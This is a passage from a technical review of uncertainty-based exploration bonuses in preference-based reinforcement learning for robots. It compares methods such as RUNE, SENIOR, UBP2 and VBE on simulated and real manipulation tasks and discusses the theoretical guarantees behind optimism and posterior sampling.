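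*RIME* (2024), which introduced the label-filtering method of that name, used a scripted teacher that gave wrong answers up to 30% of the time. All methods used disagreement sampling, with ten runs per task at each error rate. RUNE's average score was lower than PEBBLE's on all six tasks, from 84% of PEBBLE's score on Walker to 46% on Hammer. Contradictory answers may keep the reward models in disagreement, so the bonus sends the policy to states where the labels are bad. But two extensions of PEBBLE without such a bonus, including MRN, also did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks, so the bonus may not be the main cause.

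Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, tested a similar bonus on a simulated walker and a drone learning to fly vertical loops. At each step they draw a random number from a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the ensemble's, then add its absolute value to the reward. The bonus averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation, and its weight does not decay. An extra loss term pulls the average standard deviation towards 0.05 to keep the ensemble members from becoming identical. The bonus therefore averages roughly 0.04 per step and, unlike RUNE's, is not meant to disappear.

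Merk and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, with three runs for each version.

| Version | Walker | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| With a loss that allows for uncertain rewards | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| With the bonus as well | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| With resetting of the worst reward model as well | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |

The bonus raised the walker's score but nearly halved the drone's. The final version of the method also resets one reward model before each retraining, choosing the one that predicts the newest answers worst. With this change, the drone's score rose above its level before the bonus. Merk and colleagues think resetting keeps the ensemble varied, which makes its disagreement more meaningful. But the drone's drop after adding the bonus, measured over three runs, is smaller than its standard error. They also did not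 test resetting without the bonus, so we can't tell from the final score whether the bonus helped.

### When the bonus fails to shrink

A count-based bonus falls each time the robot returns to a state, but RUNE's standard deviation changes only when the reward models are retrained. Liang and colleagues' settings allow 10,000 steps between feedback sessions, during which the policy can keep returning to the same uncertain state for almost the same bonus. The next session reduces the bonus only if its queries provide information about that state.

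Disagreement sampling makes such queries more likely, but it measures disagreement about whole clips, while the bonus measures disagreement about single steps. Suppose one model gives two consecutive steps rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and another gives them −0.5 and 0.5. Each step has a standard deviation of 0.5 and gets a bonus. But the two rewards sum to 0 under both models, so the models make the same prediction for any clip that contains both steps if they agree on the rest of the clip. Only a clip that contains one step without the other can show which model is right. Constant offsets between the models cause a similar problem.

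Once the teacher has answered the last query, only the decaying weight can reduce the bonus. On Door Close, 500 queries at 50 per session run out after about 100,000 steps. With the slowest decay rate, the weight is still 37% of its starting value at that point.

Uncertain states may also be irrelevant to the task. Ni and colleagues mapped where the arm went as it learned Door Lock and found that RUNE did not concentrate on the area around the lock during the period they plotted. This is a single map from one task, but it is consistent with RUNE's success rate on Door Lock, which was well below PEBBLE's.

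### Rewards for noise

Some exploration bonuses keep rewarding an agent for observing randomness it already understands. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for a simple machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent starts by either inspecting the machine or playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Playing keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours generated by a rule the agent already knows.

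Inspecting is the better way to explore, because an agent that has inspected the machine could generate realistic display output for itself, while an agent that has played cannot work out the hidden answer. Yet a standard count-based bonus favours playing whenever the agent sums its rewards over at least 64 steps, because the display keeps producing varied observations. A reward for surprising observations also favours playing, however heavily the agent discounts the future.

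Disagreement between models is less exposed to this problem. Several networks trained to predict a random display can all learn the same average, so they agree even though each still makes errors. The simulated arms in RUNE's tests probably behave too predictably to show this advantage over the prediction-error bonus. Reward models that take camera images as input can still be misled, because they may disagree about every new pattern on a background screen until they have been trained on enough labelled clips to ignore it.

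Viteri and colleagues also proved that the total information an agent gains about its environment, summed without discounting, increases with every improvement in exploration if there are finitely many possible environments and the agent rules none of them out. With discounting or a time limit, rewards for learning can be higher for a policy that learns less but spreads its learning over more steps. Robot learners such as PEBBLE discount future rewards, so the proof does not apply to them even if their uncertainty estimates are perfect.

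### Adding up uncertainty over a trajectory

The policy maximises the sum of its rewards, including the bonuses. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on exploration for language-model reasoning, explains why summing the bonuses can overstate how uncertain the return is. If the errors at different steps are independent, their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the return is the square root of that sum. Over $H$ steps with a standard deviation of 1 each, the return has a standard deviation of $\sqrt H$, while bonuses equal to each step's standard deviation add up to $H$. For a 100-step trajectory, the standard deviation is 10 and the bonuses total 100.

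A smaller weight reduces the total but does not correct the comparison between trajectories. Suppose one trajectory has 100 steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has four steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.8, and no uncertainty elsewhere.

| Path | Sum of the standard deviations | Standard deviation of the return, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 slightly uncertain steps | 10 | 1.0 |
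| 4 very uncertain steps | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The bonus favours the first path at any weight, although the second path's return is more uncertain. Zhang and colleagues warn that such errors can cause prolonged, inefficient exploration of long but unpromising paths.

However, a reward model's errors at different steps are probably not independent, since a model that overrates one moment of a gait is likely to overrate the next. If every model is consistently too high or too low along the whole path, the sum of the standard deviations is exactly right. With an ensemble, we can avoid assuming independence by adding up each model's rewards along the path and then taking the standard deviation of the totals. The result never exceeds the sum of the separate standard deviations. RUNE cannot easily do this because it stores one bonus per step and its critic adds up the bonuses.

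### States the policy has never visited

Wahab and colleagues point out that a bonus added to the reward for a state works only after the robot has visited that state. The visit puts the bonus in the buffer, and only then can the critic learn to value the actions that lead there. The bonus therefore encourages the robot to return but does not directly encourage the first visit. RUNE's reward models could calculate the uncertainty of an unvisited state, but RUNE cannot predict which actions would lead to it.

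Their own method, VBE, which trains networks to match fixed random ones, adds its bonus to the estimated value of an action instead of the reward. For each fixed network $f$, it constructs a reward for which $f$ is the correct value function:

$$r = f(s, a) - \gamma f(s', a')$$

If $f$ gives the current action a value of 5 and the next action a value of 4, and γ is 0.9, this reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. A second network learns values from these rewards in the usual way. Adding the discounted value of the next action to the reward gives 1.4 + 3.6 = 5, so the second network can in principle learn to match $f$ exactly.

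When the agent chooses an action, VBE increases each action's value by the largest gap between any learned network and its fixed counterpart. This gap is usually large before the agent first tries an action, which makes the agent more likely to choose that action. The gap can shrink to zero as the agent gains experience. VBE did better than two reward-bonus methods on several classic exploration tasks with known rewards. It would need to be extended for preference learning, because it measures how familiar an action is, not whether the teacher's answers have determined its value.

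### Planning with several ensembles

UBP2, the planning method of Nabail and colleagues, can consider uncertain states before the robot reaches them, because it also learns to predict the robot's movements. It trains ensembles for the reward, the dynamics (what state follows an action) and the value of a state. At each time step, it does the following:

1. It samples 512 sequences of actions and uses the dynamics models to predict where each one would lead over the next 7 or 11 steps.
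2. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the predicted value of its final state, with bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value.
3. It keeps the best 64 sequences, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats this for six rounds.
4. The robot takes the first action of the resulting plan, and the process starts again.

The algorithm adjusts the weights of the three bonuses automatically. It also trains a separate policy on the predicted rewards alone and switches to it when the query budget runs out, so that the bonuses no longer influence the robot's behavior.

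On ten Meta-World tasks, with 500 to 10,000 queries, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over the course of training, compared with 61% for RUNE. UBP2 did better than RUNE on nine of the ten tasks. A version of UBP2 without any bonuses or special query selection averaged 63%, so planning alone does not explain the lead. With camera images as input, however, a method without planning did better than UBP2 on the simulated running robot Cheetah.

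To separate exploration from query selection, Nabail and colleagues removed one component at a time, with five runs per task.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5% |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3% |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| Without its query selection rule | 69.3% |
| Without all four | 62.6% |

The reward bonus, the part most like RUNE, made almost no difference here. Its effect also varied with the other components. Adding it lowered the average from 72.5% to 69.8% in a version with the value bonus but no dynamics bonus, and raised it from 70.8% to 74.3% in a version with the dynamics bonus but no value bonus. Adding the dynamics bonus helped in every such comparison.

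Uncertainty about the reward may still be useful. Each value network learns from the predictions of its own reward model, so the value bonus contains some disagreement about rewards even without the reward bonus. But the results suggest that much of the benefit came from learning how the arm and the objects move, which RUNE is not designed to do.

Query selection mattered about as much as the dynamics bonus. UBP2 scores each pair of clips by adding the mean and standard deviation of the models' predicted probabilities that the first clip wins. Predictions of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 score 0.87, while predictions of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98 score 0.98. The rule can therefore favor a pair whose answer the models already predict confidently, much as the best rules in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments did. In a separate test on difficult arm tasks, UBP2's rule did better than disagreement and entropy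 sampling.

### Following the teacher's preferences

The bonus in SENIOR does not use the spread of the reward models at all. Ni and colleagues wanted the arm to explore places that seem relevant to the teacher but that it has seldom visited. For a gripper position $p$, they estimate how densely such positions occur in the preference data, $f_P$, and in recent samples from the replay buffer, $f_E$. The bonus depends on the ratio:

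$$g(p) = \frac{f_P(p)}{f_E(p)}$$

Suppose positions near a lock have a density of 0.6 in the preference data but 0.2 in the buffer samples, while positions near the arm's starting point have densities of 0.3 and 0.6. The ratios are 3 and 0.5, so the bonus is larger near the lock. SENIOR rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1, multiplies them by a weight that starts at 0.1 and decays, and adds the result to the learned reward. As the arm spends more time near the lock, the buffer density $f_E$ rises there and the bonus falls, without further answers from the teacher.

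This avoids one of RUNE's weaknesses, but the bonus does little to attract the arm to positions that appear in no labelled clip, because their $f_P$ is low. SENIOR relies on its early exploration and query selection to bring the important positions into the preference data first.

Ni and colleagues tested the two parts of SENIOR separately on all six tasks, starting from MRN. The bonus and the selection rule each improved on MRN alone, and the two together learned fastest. The selection rule contributed most on Door Lock and the bonus on Handle Press. SENIOR averaged 97%, compared with 70% for MRN with RUNE's bonus.

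They also transferred policies to a real robot arm and ran each one 20 times on four tasks with doors and boxes. The average success rate was 84% for SENIOR, 58% for MRN with RUNE's bonus and 50% for MRN alone. These figures come from the best policy among all the training runs, so they are a better guide to what a method can achieve than to what it usually achieves.

*PB²* (2025) produces varied behaviour by training a population of policies. One policy maximises the learned reward. The others also earn a bonus when a classifier can identify from the robot's state which policy is in control. With four policies, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so the bonus is ln(0.9/0.25), or 1.28, when the classifier gives the correct policy a probability of 90%, and zero when it gives 25%. The algorithm then draws recent trajectories from every policy for its queries. The method does not require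 a reliable uncertainty estimate, but the robot has to collect experience for several policies.

### What theory supports

Theorists have studied the same problem under assumptions that allow proofs. One approach is optimism, in which the algorithm keeps a confidence set of all the reward functions that fit the answers well enough and follows the policy with the highest return under any of them. The policy is good if that return is real. Otherwise, the new answers should rule out the reward function that made the policy look good, which limits how many times the algorithm can make the same mistake.

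*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies optimism to rewards and values together. Its algorithm searches for the reward function $R$ and value function $f$ that maximise:

$$\lambda\left[f(s_1) - \hat V^{\text{ref}}_R\right] - L_{\text{value}}(f, R) - L_{\text{pref}}(R)$$

The first term is the predicted return from the starting state $s_1$ minus the estimated return of a fixed reference policy. The other two terms penalise values inconsistent with the rewards, and rewards that fit the teacher's answers badly. In episodes of equal length, subtracting the reference policy's return cancels any constant added to every reward, so the algorithm cannot inflate a policy's score by adding one.

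RUNE adds a bonus for uncertainty, as optimistic algorithms do, but its weight is much too small for their usual guarantee. That guarantee needs a weight large enough for the mean plus the bonus to be at least as high as the true reward. For pulling the door, the mean plus the initial bonus was 0.31, which would be too low if the model that predicted 0.79 were right. In the analysis of UBP2, the weights needed may grow with the number of episodes, while RUNE's weight decays to zero.

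Posterior sampling, an alternative to optimism, draws one plausible reward function at random, acts as if it were true, and draws another after receiving more answers. With an ensemble, this could mean training a policy on one randomly chosen member at a time. This would avoid adding up standard deviations, because each member gives a consistent reward to the whole trajectory. A constant offset in a member's rewards would not change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. But a three-member ensemble has only three reward functions to try, and each may need its own policy.

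*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws its reward parameters from a confidence set widened by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. One version of the algorithm tries to earn a high return while it learns, and another only explores. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues sample both a reward function and a model of the environment. They start from existing comparisons, whose quality may be poor, and then collect new ones. They prove a bound on the simple regret, which is how far the final policy falls short of the best one, averaged over a prior distribution over environments.

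An algorithm can also finish exploring before it asks the teacher anything. *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?* presents one that first collects trajectories varied enough to learn any reward in a given class, and proves that this takes fewer answers than earlier theoretical work required. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If one feature is the angle of a door, for example, comparing two clips can reveal its weight only if the angle differs between them, so the robot has to move the door first. PEBBLE's opening exploration phase is similar, but it has neither known features nor a guarantee that it covers all of them.

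### From the proofs to deep ensembles

Nabail and colleagues provide the closest link between these proofs and a method for robots. They bound UBP2's cumulative regret, the total return it loses over $N$ episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out the factor for the planning horizon and the error in the value function, the bound grows as:

$$\sqrt N \left(\Gamma_d^{3/2} + \Gamma_r^{3/2}\right)$$

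Here $\Gamma_d$ and $\Gamma_r$ measure how much there is to learn about the dynamics and the reward. If they grow slowly enough, the average loss per episode approaches zero. The proof replaces the neural networks with Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly. It also assumes that the true functions are smooth in a particular sense, that the planner always finds the best plan, and that errors in the value function do not accumulate too quickly.

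Even under these assumptions, the bound is useful only in the very long run, far beyond the few thousand episodes for which a robot might train. For one common type of smooth function with ten input dimensions, $\Gamma$ grows as the eleventh power of the logarithm of $N$. After 10,000 episodes, $\sqrt N$ is 100, but $\Gamma^{3/2}$ is around $10^{16}$, ignoring constant factors.

The assumption most relevant to ensembles is calibration. With high probability, the error in the predicted reward must be no larger than a known multiple of the predicted uncertainty, for every state and action:

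$$\left|r(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\right| \le \beta\, \sigma(s,a)$$

If all three reward models predict the same wrong reward, as ensemble members sometimes do, σ is zero and no value of β satisfies this condition. The bonus is also zero, so nothing encourages the robot to visit the state and correct the mistake.

Another gap is that a Gaussian process normally learns from measured values, while the teacher only says which of two clips is better. Nabail and colleagues assume that the reward model becomes well calibrated anyway. They acknowledge that their proof could treat preference learning more explicitly, and that a small ensemble of neural networks may not meet the calibration condition. They regard the ensemble's members only as approximate samples from the range of plausible models. The theory is therefore a reason to try such bonuses, but its guarantee does not cover RUNE or UBP2 as implemented.
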